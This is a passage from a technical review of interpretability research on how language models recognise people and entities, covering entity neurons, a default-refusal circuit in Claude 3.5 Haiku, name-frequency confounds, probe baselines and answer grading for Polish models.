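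The team therefore tested whether each candidate affects what the model can recall. They multiplied its activation by a negative number, which reversed its usual contribution to the residual stream. With a multiplier of −3 on Barack Obama's neuron, recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale that uses answers about unfamiliar names as a baseline. Recall of facts about Trump hardly changed, at 0.996. This is a stronger intervention than switching the neuron off (multiplying by zero). It shows that the neuron can block recall of facts about Obama, but not how much recall normally depends on it.

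Yona and colleagues call a neuron trustworthy if suppressing it causes a substantial loss for its own entity without disrupting the model in general. Automatic checks, which also took into account whether the neuron was in an early layer, accepted 131 of the 200. For people, 26 of 48 passed (54%), compared with 69% for other entities. With so few people, the gap may be due to chance. The neurons for Obama, Trump, Abraham Lincoln and Michael Jackson passed. Those for George Washington, Mark Twain, Muhammad Ali and Helen of Troy did not, although Helen's neuron passed for Troy.

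The figure of 26 needs some care, because the people include "David", "Paul", "Peter" and "Prince", as well as gods such as Thor and Krishna. A neuron for "Peter" might respond to a common first name rather than to one person. Of the 16 single-word names, 11 passed, compared with only 15 of the 32 names that the model has to put together from several words.

The next experiment tried to supply a person without the name. The team replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's vector at X to an average over many entities. Then they activated one person's neuron at that position. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. With the real names in place, the model passed on 109 of 262 questions, and the team used these 109 for the comparison:

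| Change at X | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average vector only | 1.8% |
| Average vector and another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average vector and the right neuron | 63.3% |

One neuron was nearly always as good as five, working for 41 of 79 entities compared with 42. The controls make it unlikely that the model was just guessing common answers. But Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, which they admit may make the result look better than it is. The strongest setting moved the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name does. An effect at that strength is weak evidence about the neuron's ordinary role, as with the steering of Gemma's latents.

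Most misspellings and rephrasings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and "Paris" in several scripts led to another. So a model may well treat an altered name such as "Tim Dumcan" as a misspelling of the famous one.

The results vary a great deal between models. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. In other model families, far fewer neurons passed the two tests:

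| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Of these, also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in OLMo, the best of the others, suppressing one entity's neuron also reduced recall about the entity used as a control.

Neurons like Obama's need not contradict the Google DeepMind experiment on Michael Jordan, in which different neurons mattered for different facts. The two studies used different models, and Qwen may store people differently from Pythia. Their methods also differed. Nanda and colleagues replaced activations with ordinary averages and compared nine facts about one person, while Yona and colleagues pushed activations far outside their usual range and generally used two questions per entity. Forcing a neuron to an extreme value can switch recall on or off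 even if the model stores the facts elsewhere.

Storing everybody a model has read about would also take a lot of neurons if each person needed their own. Yona and colleagues found their clearest effects for popular entities and did not test obscure or invented people, so their results don't show whether the lack of such a neuron could indicate that a model doesn't know somebody.

### Keeping track of a person without knowing them

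A model's representations of people have to distinguish people who share a name and link different names for the same person. "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, and a text may call Barack Obama "the former president". In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether the activations of five models group mentions by the person or thing they refer to.

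Since a model can't use words that come after a name, the team gave it each text twice in a row and took the vector at the last token of the name in the second copy. They then drew a cluster around the average vector for each entity. Purity is the share of mentions in the cluster that refer to the entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's mentions that fall inside the cluster. The $F_1$ score combines the two:

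$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{purity} \times \text{inverse purity}}{\text{purity} + \text{inverse purity}}$$

Suppose a text collection mentions Joe Biden ten times, and his cluster contains six of those mentions and two mentions of Bill Clinton. Purity is 0.75, inverse purity is 0.6 and $F_1$ is about 0.67.

Sakata and colleagues summarised these scores over easy and difficult names. The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 where one name could refer to several entities, and 0.66 to 0.8 where one entity had several names. Llama-2 7B's score for shared names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. The vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together before the first layer but had separated by layer 8. Entities with very different names remained difficult. The model scored only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which was also called Taugrés.

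The team first reduced each vector to 20 dimensions chosen to best separate the labelled entities, so some of the separation comes from the method. But older word vectors that ignore context scored lower after the same reduction, and the improvement over the first eight layers must come from the model.

These scores measure whether a model can tell entities apart, not whether it has learned anything about them. All the entities are real, and each had at least five mentions in the data. The surrounding text could also account for much of a model's score. If five articles describe the same unknown footballer at the same club, a model might group the mentions by context even if the name was not in its training data.

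Morand and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models can handle names they haven't learned. They feed the vector at a name's last token back into the model and add a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. When Phi-2 could not see the original text, success depended more on how often a name occurs in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, than on how many tokens the name has. For frequent names, the last token's vector was usually enough to reproduce the whole name, but for rare names it often wasn't.

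Phi-2 did much better when it could see the text. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because the model has to work out where the name begins. When the team used random three-token sequences instead of names, Phi-2 reproduced at most 19% of them, against 93% of the names, even with new prompt vectors trained for the task. Language models therefore seem to process a name as a unit. Morand and colleagues conclude that this extends to names the models did not see in training, but the evidence for this comes from the setting in which the model can copy the name from the text.

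A model can therefore represent a name without knowing the person it refers to. If a story introduces an invented basketball player called Wilson Brown, a model can find his name, copy it and distinguish him from his teammates, even though it learned nothing about him in training. A probe that detects only whether the model treats a string of tokens as a name could score well against random text without measuring whether the model recognizes the person.

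### A refusal that is on by default

A chat model also needs a mechanism by which familiarity with a name affects whether it answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises research on how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The researchers compared a question about Michael Jordan with the same question about "Michael Batkin", a name unfamiliar to the model.

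The researchers start with a cross-layer transcoder, a version of the transcoders used on Gemma that spans several layers. For each prompt, they estimate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and the model's next token. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

When asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. In the graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming one, while a group of "can't answer" features pushed it towards the apology. The "can't answer" features received much of their input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that refusal is the default. They also received input from features for unfamiliar names. The individual tokens of the name and a general feature for first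 names activated the unfamiliar-name features, so those may also be on unless something suppresses them.

Features specific to Jordan activated a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "basketball". On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about his name suppresses the "can't answer" features, so it does not need to detect that he is unknown.

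The default seems to come from chat training. When the researchers left out the conversation format and had Haiku complete a sentence about Batkin's sport, it wrote "pickleball". This is expected of a model trained to continue text, because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport.

To test the account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave answers that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, Ferrando and colleagues found that steering with the unknown latent affected refusals much more than steering with the known one. The models and steering strengths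 differ, so the comparison is loose, but some chat models may lack Haiku's default refusal.

### When familiarity switches off the refusal

The same mechanism could explain why a model sometimes invents facts about people whose names it recognizes. When the researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it answered that it could not confidently name one.

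| Person | "Known answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Active | Inactive or weak | Correct sport |
| Michael Batkin | Too weak to suppress refusal | Active | Declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | Some weakly active | Suppressed | Wrong paper |
| Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines |

The researchers think Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and that this was enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers. When they strongly inhibited the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined. This supports the idea that the "known answer" features had stopped the refusal.

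The Karpathy example also suggests that "known answer" is a misleading name for these features. They were active even though the model didn't know the answer, so "familiar topic" would be a better description. The two are easy to confuse because the researchers label a feature partly by looking at the texts that activate it, and for most famous people, a model that knows the name can also answer common questions about them.

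This evidence comes from a handful of prompts. It shows how one invented answer could arise, but not how often familiarity has this effect or how many of Haiku's mistakes about real people it explains. Anthropic's researchers also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activations, which they take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Results from such large changes call for caution, because in Che and Li's experiments on Gemma, a latent that had a large effect at extreme values had little or none at ordinary ones.

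Attribution graphs of this kind show what attention heads move between tokens, but they don't explain why the heads attend to some tokens and not others. This is also a serious gap for recognition, because the graphs could miss two effects. In Gemma, the heads that retrieve facts attend less to unknown names, and in Pythia, an early layer seems to affect whether such heads look up an athlete's sport at all. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

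Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can only look for a similar circuit in open ones. Some chat models seem to lack a working default refusal, since the Bielik models hardly ever declined to answer.

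## Name frequency, popularity and wording as rival explanations

Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin differ in more than what Haiku has learned about them. The full name "Michael Jordan" appears many times in the model's training data, "Jordan" is a much more common word than "Batkin", and Jordan himself is far more popular. A feature or probe that separates the two names could be responding to any of these differences. Researchers often group them as "frequency", but they can vary independently.

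### Four kinds of frequency

A rare full name can have common parts, and a full name can be common even if nobody famous has it. The table compares five names on four properties.

| Name | First name and surname | Full name in text | Best-known bearer | People with the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Johnson | Very common | Common | No one stands out | Thousands |
| Giannis Antetokounmpo | Rare in English | Common | Basketball star | Probably one |
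| Elizabeth Warren | Common | Common | US senator | Many |
| A lower-league player with an unusual surname | Rare | Rare | The player | Very few |
| An invented mix of two ordinary names | Common | Rare or absent | Nobody | None, if the checks worked |

A common name such as "Mary Johnson" is a useful test of recognition. It appears in obituaries, staff lists and court records, so a model has probably been trained on it many times without learning much about any one woman. If a probe gives the name a high familiarity score, the score reflects the familiar string rather than knowledge of a person.

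A little notation makes the difference clearer. Let $c(s,p)$ be the number of times the string $s$ refers to the person $p$ in the training text. The frequency of the string, $F$, and the number of mentions of the person, $E$, are then different sums:

$$F(s) = \sum_p c(s,p) \qquad\qquad E(p) = \sum_s c(s,p)$$

If "Mary Johnson" occurs 1,000 times and refers to 500 women twice each, the name's frequency $F$ is 1,000, but the name adds only 2 to each woman's $E$, the number of times she is mentioned. Barack Obama's $E$ includes mentions of his full name as well as "Obama", "the former president" and every "he" that refers to him.

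Who a name most likely refers to also depends on which part of the name a text uses. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build databases of facts, points out that "Trump" most likely means Donald Trump, but "Donald" more likely means Donald Duck.

Most tools for searching training text count strings, but the same string can refer to different things. In Wikipedia's article about the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, "Buffalo" is sometimes his football team and sometimes the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to count people and other entities instead. It linked mentions in English Wikipedia to entries in Wikidata, using hyperlinks, a program that matches names to entries, and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. Over 97% of the passages retrieved this way mentioned the right entity, however many were retrieved,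 while the figure for string searches fell as low as 27%.

### Separating names by length alone

Invented names often break into more tokens than famous ones. Suppose four famous names have 2, 3, 3 and 4 tokens, and four invented ones have 3, 4, 4 and 5. A classifier that knows nothing about people could simply guess that the longer name in each pair is the invented one. It scores 1 when that is right, 0 when it is wrong, and ½ when the lengths are equal:

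| | Invented, 3 tokens | Invented, 4 | Invented, 4 | Invented, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, 2 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Famous, 3 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Famous, 3 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Famous, 4 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The scores add up to 13 out of 16, so the AUROC is 0.81. A probe's AUROC of 0.81 on these eight names would not be evidence of recognition.

Brzezinka calculated the same baseline for famous and invented Polish names. Each value below is the AUROC from token count alone.

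| Names | Tokenizer of the 1.5B and 4.5B models | Tokenizer of the 7B and 11B models |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Cities | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Writers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Musicians | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Length therefore helps somewhat to spot invented athletes, but it can't account for probes that separate the groups almost perfectly. The evidence from writers and musicians is even stronger, because length does no better than guessing on them and the probes still scored 0.99 or more.

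Names of equal length can still differ, for example in how rare their tokens are. Galeone and colleagues' obviously fake names were easy to detect from a token's vector before the first layer, so a baseline using those vectors would be stricter than one using only length.

The depth at which probes improve also doesn't show whether they rely on spelling or on something the model retrieves. Brzezinka's probes improve sharply between about 15% and 30% of the way through the Bielik models. This might mean that they depend on retrieval, but a probe that relied on spelling would also work only after attention had moved information about the name to the token being read. That token is the last in the prompt and is the same for every name, so its vector contains nothing about the name before the first layer.

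### Two control comparisons

Brzezinka uses the obscure names to make two more comparisons. The first is between famous athletes and obscure real ones, so every name has a natural spelling. The second is between obscure athletes and invented ones, and the models should know neither group. For each model, the table shows the score from the better concentration measure (how strongly activity is concentrated in a few neurons) and the score from token count alone.

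| Model | Famous against obscure | Token count alone | Obscure against invented | Token count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 4.5B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 7B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Famous and obscure athletes separated at 0.97 to 1.00, about as well as famous and invented ones or better, and a probe scored at least 0.998. The oddness of invented names alone would not explain this, because the obscure athletes are real. The two larger models provide the cleaner test, because famous and obscure names are about equally long under their tokenizer. Obscure names are longer under the smaller models' tokenizer, so the comparison does not control for length in those models.

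It also doesn't control for popularity. Famous athletes have more page views, articles and name mentions than obscure ones. One would expect near-perfect separation whether the activations reflected knowledge of the athletes or only how often the model had read each name.

If the activations reflected only knowledge of people, the obscure and invented athletes should have been impossible to separate. But the concentration measures separated them with scores of 0.70 to 0.82, and the probe with scores of 0.82 to 0.91. The smallest model's concentration score of 0.70 is no higher than Brzezinka's shuffled labels can produce when the best layer is chosen each time, but the probe's scores are too high for that explanation. The activations seem to reflect something about the invented names themselves, perhaps their spelling or, in the larger models, their length. The models may also have learned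 a little about the obscure athletes, since even a lower-league player appears in some match reports.

Brzezinka treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on how much wording and plausibility could contribute to separating famous from invented names. That doesn't follow, because famous names can differ from invented ones in ways that obscure names don't, such as length. In the two smaller models, token count hardly separates obscure from invented athletes (0.52) but does separate famous from invented ones (0.68). The comparison of famous and obscure athletes is better evidence against odd spelling as the explanation, since it contains no invented names.

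The trace is too weak to be much use to a developer. Brzezinka warns against using these measures to decide whether an unfamiliar person is obscure or doesn't exist.

### The wording of the question

Brzezinka's test puts every athlete's name in the same question, so the wording can't by itself create a difference between famous and invented athletes. Wording becomes a problem when researchers train a probe on one question and apply it to another. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on "What is …?" questions about cities scored only 0.64 on "Who is …?" questions about athletes. A similar probe in the largest model scored 0.65 on musicians.

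A new question could affect a probe in two ways. If it simply adds the same vector $v$ to the activations $h$ for every name, the probe's score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot v$$

Every score shifts by the same amount, $w \cdot v$, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, although a fixed cut-off for declining to answer would be wrong. A fall in AUROC to 0.64 must therefore have another cause. Either the question or the type of entity changes the direction in which famous and invented names differ.

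Brzezinka's rerun with one shared question suggests that both matter, since it restored transfer from writers to cities but not fully from cities to writers. The rerun left out athletes, so it is unknown how much of the fall to 0.64 was due to wording.

The effect also varies between models. With the original questions, transfer between groups of people was better than transfer involving cities by about 0.13 in the 7B and 11B models, but the smallest model showed no such gap. All three questions asked for a one-sentence answer, so a detector trained on such questions might do worse on a request for a full biography. A developer would have to test that separately.

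### First names that bring a famous person to mind

Part of a name can be enough to suggest a celebrity. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave older language models a first name and checked which word the models predicted next. They tested each name alone and in the opening of a CNN report, a new biography and an introduction to a best friend. The table shows the largest GPT-2 model's most likely continuation in each case except the introduction, along with each first name's rank in the 1990 US census.

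| First name (rank) | Person in the news | Media mentions | Name alone | CNN report | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert (3) | Robert Mueller | 322,466 | "B.", 2% | Mueller, 82% | "F.", 14% |
| Elizabeth (5) | Elizabeth Warren | 58,370 | A comma, 5% | Warren, 90% | Taylor, 17% |
| Donald (15) | Donald Trump | 2,844,894 | Trump, 71% | Trump, 99% | Trump, 93% |
| Marco (363) | Marco Rubio | 56,224 | Rubio, 15% | Rubio, 98% | Polo, 68% |
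| Bernie (757) | Bernie Sanders | 97,104 | Sanders, 67% | Sanders, 96% | Sanders, 85% |

Mueller, who led the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election, had more than three times as many media mentions as Sanders. Yet "Bernie" by itself suggested Sanders, while "Robert" hardly suggested anyone. The reason is probably that a much larger share of Bernies in the news are Bernie Sanders. A model that had learned the proportions in its training text would predict a surname with a probability of roughly

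$$P(\text{surname} \mid \text{first name}) \approx \frac{F(\text{full name})}{F(\text{first name})}$$

If 100 of the 150 Bernies in a text collection are Bernie Sanders, the probability that a Bernie is Sanders is 67%. If 300 of the 100,000 Roberts are Robert Mueller, the probability that a Robert is Mueller is 0.3%, even though Mueller's full name occurs three times as often as Sanders's.

The opening of a text affects which surname is likely to follow a first name, so "Marco" leads to "Rubio" in a news report and to "Polo" in a biography. Even when the sentence introduced a best friend called Donald, GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 34%.

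First names can have this effect too. Shwartz and colleagues had each model write 50 continuations of sentences such as "Bernie is a", removed the first name, and trained classifiers to tell which of two names a text came from. The classifiers had an average $F_1$ score of 0.97 for Bernie, compared with 0.55 across all the names. The name of an invented athlete called Bernie could therefore activate features related to Senator Bernie Sanders, and a researcher using a probe might mistake these for knowledge of the athlete.

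Which first names a model associates with a famous person depends on its training text. With the CNN opening, the largest GPT-2 predicted the right surname for 62% of the people in the news, but the original GPT, trained on fiction, was right for only 7%. These models are old, and newer ones may make better use of the rest of the sentence. A researcher can easily repeat the check by giving each first name to the model being tested, then drop any that it completes with a celebrity's surname.

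### Counting people in the training text

Researchers can test how well page views substitute for name frequency when a model's developer has published all its training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) did this in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* for two OLMo models, whose training text has 7.4 trillion tokens. They drew 5,000 people at random from Wikidata, counted how often each person's name and aliases occur in the text, and kept the 200 with the highest counts and the 200 with the lowest. They did the same for places, organisations, artworks and products.

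For people, the counts had a rank correlation of 0.82 with Wikipedia page views. This sounds like strong support for page views, but most of it comes from comparing two extreme groups. If page views place all 200 rare people below all 200 popular ones, the correlation is already 0.75, even if page views say nothing about the order within each group. Adding the correlations within the groups gives

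$$0.75 + 0.125 \times (0.003 + 0.557) \approx 0.82$$

which matches the published figure. The correlation was 0.557 among the popular people and 0.003 among the rare ones. Page views can therefore separate stars from unknowns and give a rough ranking of the stars, but they were useless for ranking the rarest people. One reason may be that the lowest 200 counts out of 5,000 are all close to zero, which leaves little to rank.

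Mozafari and colleagues also asked the models which of two people is more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the counts from the training text, but only 0.14 among the rarest people. They conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. But all the published correlations are with the counts, so they don't show how closely the judgments follow page views.

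Popularity also affects how predictable a name looks to a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured this with the average log-probability of a name's $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, where each probability depends on the tokens before it:

$$\mathrm{Fam}(e) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log P(t_\ell \mid t_{<\ell})$$

Across 22 models, a name's average log-probability per token had a mean rank correlation of 0.70 with page views. This measure partly depends on whether the model has learned the name, although it looks like a neutral description of spelling that a researcher could use to match famous and invented names. Suppose two four-token names both begin with a token of probability 0.001. A model that has learned the first name but not the second might give each later token a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The average natural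 log-probabilities would then be −1.8 and −3.5. Matching names on this measure would remove some of the recognition the study is trying to detect.

Other work suggests that it matters what the text says about a person, not just how often it mentions them. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as which instrument a musician plays. For some relations, a single linear formula approximates how the model gets from the subject's vector $s$ to the vector $o$ that produces the answer:

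$$o \approx W s + b$$

The team tested each formula by using it to edit a subject's vector, for example so that the model would say Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that worked, which the team calls causality, had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occur together in the training text, and 0.66 with how often the subject occurs at all. Squaring these correlations shows that co-occurrence accounts for about 67% of the variation in causality and the subject's frequency for about 44%.

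The formulas worked reliably once subjects and answers had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter whether training reached this number early or late. These are averages for whole relations, so they don't mean that a model needs 1,000 mentions to learn one fact about one person. With a few worked examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B correctly answered 84% of questions about which constellation a star belongs to, although the stars and constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average.

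Merullo and colleagues also used how well the formulas worked to estimate how often a term occurs in the training text. For the answers to questions, such as "The Beatles", the estimate was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. It could still be far off for individual people. Princess Diana's name occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. Still, a model's internals contain information about frequency, and a recognition probe could pick it up.

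Raw string counts are a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often short word sequences from each question occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. On general-knowledge questions, these counts predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of about 0.6, and the model's confidence in its answer was a better predictor. The sequences included all kinds of words, so a careful count of names might predict better.

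How often a name appears in text can differ from how well people know it. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) reports that exam-question terms found more often in text were not consistently more recognisable to people. It also cites an earlier finding that texts mention yellow bananas less often than green ones, presumably because writers leave out what everyone knows. A researcher who picks "famous" names by personal judgment may therefore misjudge how often they appear in a model's training data.

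### Confound or cause

If a probe's score depends on how often a name appeared in the model's training data, a common name like "Mary Johnson" will score high, and a system that relies on the probe will let the model invent her biography. Researchers could treat name frequency as a confound and hold it constant by comparing only people whose names occur equally often.

The opposing view is that frequency is what gives a model its knowledge of people, since a model that learns only from text can't know somebody the text never mentions. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Kandpal and colleagues as showing that more training text about an entity causes a model to get better at answering questions about it. Gottesman and Geva's retraining experiment supports this, since adding paragraphs about a subject raised both accuracy and the probe's score while the name stayed the same. If researchers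 perfectly match people on the amount of training text about them, they also remove most of the differences in what the model knows about them.

Suppose a model's training text mentions 100 people ten times each and another 100 people 10,000 times each, and the model knows 5 of the first group and 90 of the second. A score based only on the number of mentions would separate known from unknown people with an AUROC of 0.93. Within each group, the score would do no better than guessing, because everyone has the same number of mentions. A comparison matched on mentions would depend on the 5 rarely mentioned people the model knows and the 10 often mentioned people it doesn't, and these 15 may be unusual in other ways.

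The two views partly concern different quantities. How often a name occurs ($F$) is a rival explanation to recognition, because a name can appear thousands of times in team sheets that give no facts about the player. The amount of text that does give facts about a person is the source of the model's knowledge, so it is not a rival explanation. Merullo and colleagues' result supports this distinction, because how often a subject appeared together with a fact mattered more than how often the subject appeared. Researchers should therefore try to compare names that occur equally often but come with different amounts of information. Frequency and information usually rise together, so this requires unusual people or specially trained models.

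Gottesman and Geva's probe predicted a model's accuracy on a subject about twice as well as page views did, so it was probably not just measuring popularity. But page views are a crude substitute for how often the subject appears in the training text, and a probe that tracked that frequency might also have predicted accuracy better than page views did.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that frequency explains which facts a model stores, but not why a model can answer each part of a question separately and still pick the wrong entity when the parts are combined.

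### A test that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would use a model with public training text, such as OLMo, and real people at every level of fame. Brzezinka concedes that showing whether familiarity grows with model size would need graded popularity of this kind. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Choose people at five levels, from about ten mentions in the training text to about 100,000, and count mentions of the person rather than the string where possible.
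2. Add real people who are nearly absent from the training text, to avoid the odd spelling of invented names. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) found such people by extracting up to 10,000 names from documents outside a model's training text, keeping uncommon ones that appeared in at least three documents, and searching the training text for them. After checks by hand, 156 names remained.
3. Match the groups on number of tokens and on how common their first names and surnames are. Morand and colleagues took a similar approach when they sorted names by both length and frequency.
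4. Ask the model several questions about each person, and pair people who have equally many mentions but very different results.
5. Put every name into at least two questions, train the probe on one wording and test it on the other.

The fourth step should be feasible even for famous people. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Llama 3 8B was correct in only 52% of cases about the most-viewed subjects. *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information* (2020) tested whether a classifier could tell which of two entities has more Wikipedia links when one has ten times, five times or only twice as many as the other. The analysis could test a recognition probe on the same increasingly difficult comparisons.

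The table shows what the two main explanations predict.

| Comparison | Probe detects familiar strings | Probe detects knowledge of a person |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary Johnson" and an equally common name with one famous bearer | Similar scores | Higher score for the famous person |
| Two people with equally common names, one of whom the model knows more about | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC clearly above 0.5 |
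| A star with rare name parts and an obscure person with common ones | Depends on whether the probe tracks the parts or the full name | Higher score for the star |

Even this design can't rule out every difference between real people. Someone the model knows well despite few mentions may have an unusual life story or a page that many websites copied. The most direct solution is to train a model on names whose use the researcher controls. The researcher could invent 300 names and divide them at random into three groups: one that never appears in the training text, one that appears 1,000 times in team sheets with no other information, and one that appears 1,000 times in sentences that give facts about the person.

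Names are assigned to groups at random, so spelling and length can't differ systematically between the groups. If the probe gave the team-sheet names the same scores as the names with facts, it would be detecting familiar strings. Gottesman and Geva's retraining had no group like the team-sheet one, because all their added text described the subject.

Gottesman and colleagues have released models that would suit such an experiment. They have 170 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on only 3.6 billion tokens of text, so a university group could afford to retrain them. However, they recall few facts and reach only 7.4% accuracy on PopQA. A clear result would show how a small model handles a name that appears many times in its training text, but researchers would have to repeat the test on a larger model before applying the result to the chat models people use.

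## Whether recognising a person means knowing facts about them

The Bielik models are the clearest example of a gap between recognising people and knowing facts about them. In models of every size, activations separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but under strict grading even the largest model gave fully correct answers for fewer than half of the 42 famous athletes.

Brzezinka had each model answer "Who is …?" five times per athlete, in one sentence, and cut the answers off at 64 tokens. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded them under two sets of rules:

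- The strict judge received a single line asking whether the answer was factually correct, with no list of facts to look for. An athlete counted as correct only if all five answers passed.
- The lenient judge required the right identity and sport. It still failed answers that added a significant false achievement, but it accepted omissions and unfinished sentences.

Some strict failures have nothing to do with knowledge. The judge could fail a sentence that was true but unfinished, and the program also recorded an error when it couldn't interpret the judge's reply. Brzezinka doesn't report how many failures had these causes.

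The table shows how many of the 42 athletes each model got right, depending on the judge and on how many of the five answers had to pass.

| Model | Strict, all five | Lenient, all five | Lenient, at least four | Lenient, at least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 | 37 | 41 |

A model that is usually right can look very unreliable if all five of its answers about an athlete must pass. If each answer independently has an 80% chance of passing, all five will pass only 33% of the time, but at least four will pass 74% of the time and at least three 94%.

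The open-ended question also affects the counts, because every detail a model adds is another chance to make a mistake. A reply saying only that Robert Lewandowski is a Polish footballer would probably pass. The smallest model's score of zero therefore doesn't mean that it has learned nothing about these athletes.

Brzezinka checked 615 of the lenient verdicts by hand and found two doubtful ones. In one, the lenient judge had failed an answer that credited the sprinter Ewa Swoboda with a European indoor title in 2018. No European indoor championships took place that year, so the lenient judge was probably right to fail it and the strict judge wrong to pass it. All the graders were Claude models, so a gap in their knowledge of Polish sport could affect every count. But the increase from the smallest model to the largest appears under both sets of rules and is too big to be grading noise.

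It makes sense for recognition to come first. A model can learn from almost any text about Lewandowski that his name goes with football and Poland. To describe his career correctly, it also has to keep his titles apart from those of many other players. But the comparison favours recognition, because recognition scores start so close to 1.0 that they couldn't show any improvement with model size.

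### Correct and false answers about famous athletes

If the activations reflected whether a model has its facts right, they should also separate the famous athletes it describes correctly from those it describes falsely. Brzezinka tested this within the 42 famous athletes, using the lenient judge. The table includes only comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group. It shows the AUROC for the better measure of how strongly activity is concentrated in a few neurons, for the probe, and for a single run with shuffled labels.

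| Model | Passes required | False / correct | Concentration | Probe | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4 | 31 / 11 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 1.5B | 3 | 23 / 19 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 5 | 26 / 16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 4 | 17 / 25 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 5 | 18 / 24 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 7B | 4 | 12 / 30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 7B | 3 | 8 / 34 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
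| 11B | 5 | 9 / 33 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

These results don't form a pattern. In the 7B model, the probe's score rises from 0.71 to 0.90 when four passes are required instead of five, although the activations are the same and only six athletes change groups. With five required passes, the probe separates shuffled labels better than the real ones. In the 11B model, the concentration measures do no better than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word.

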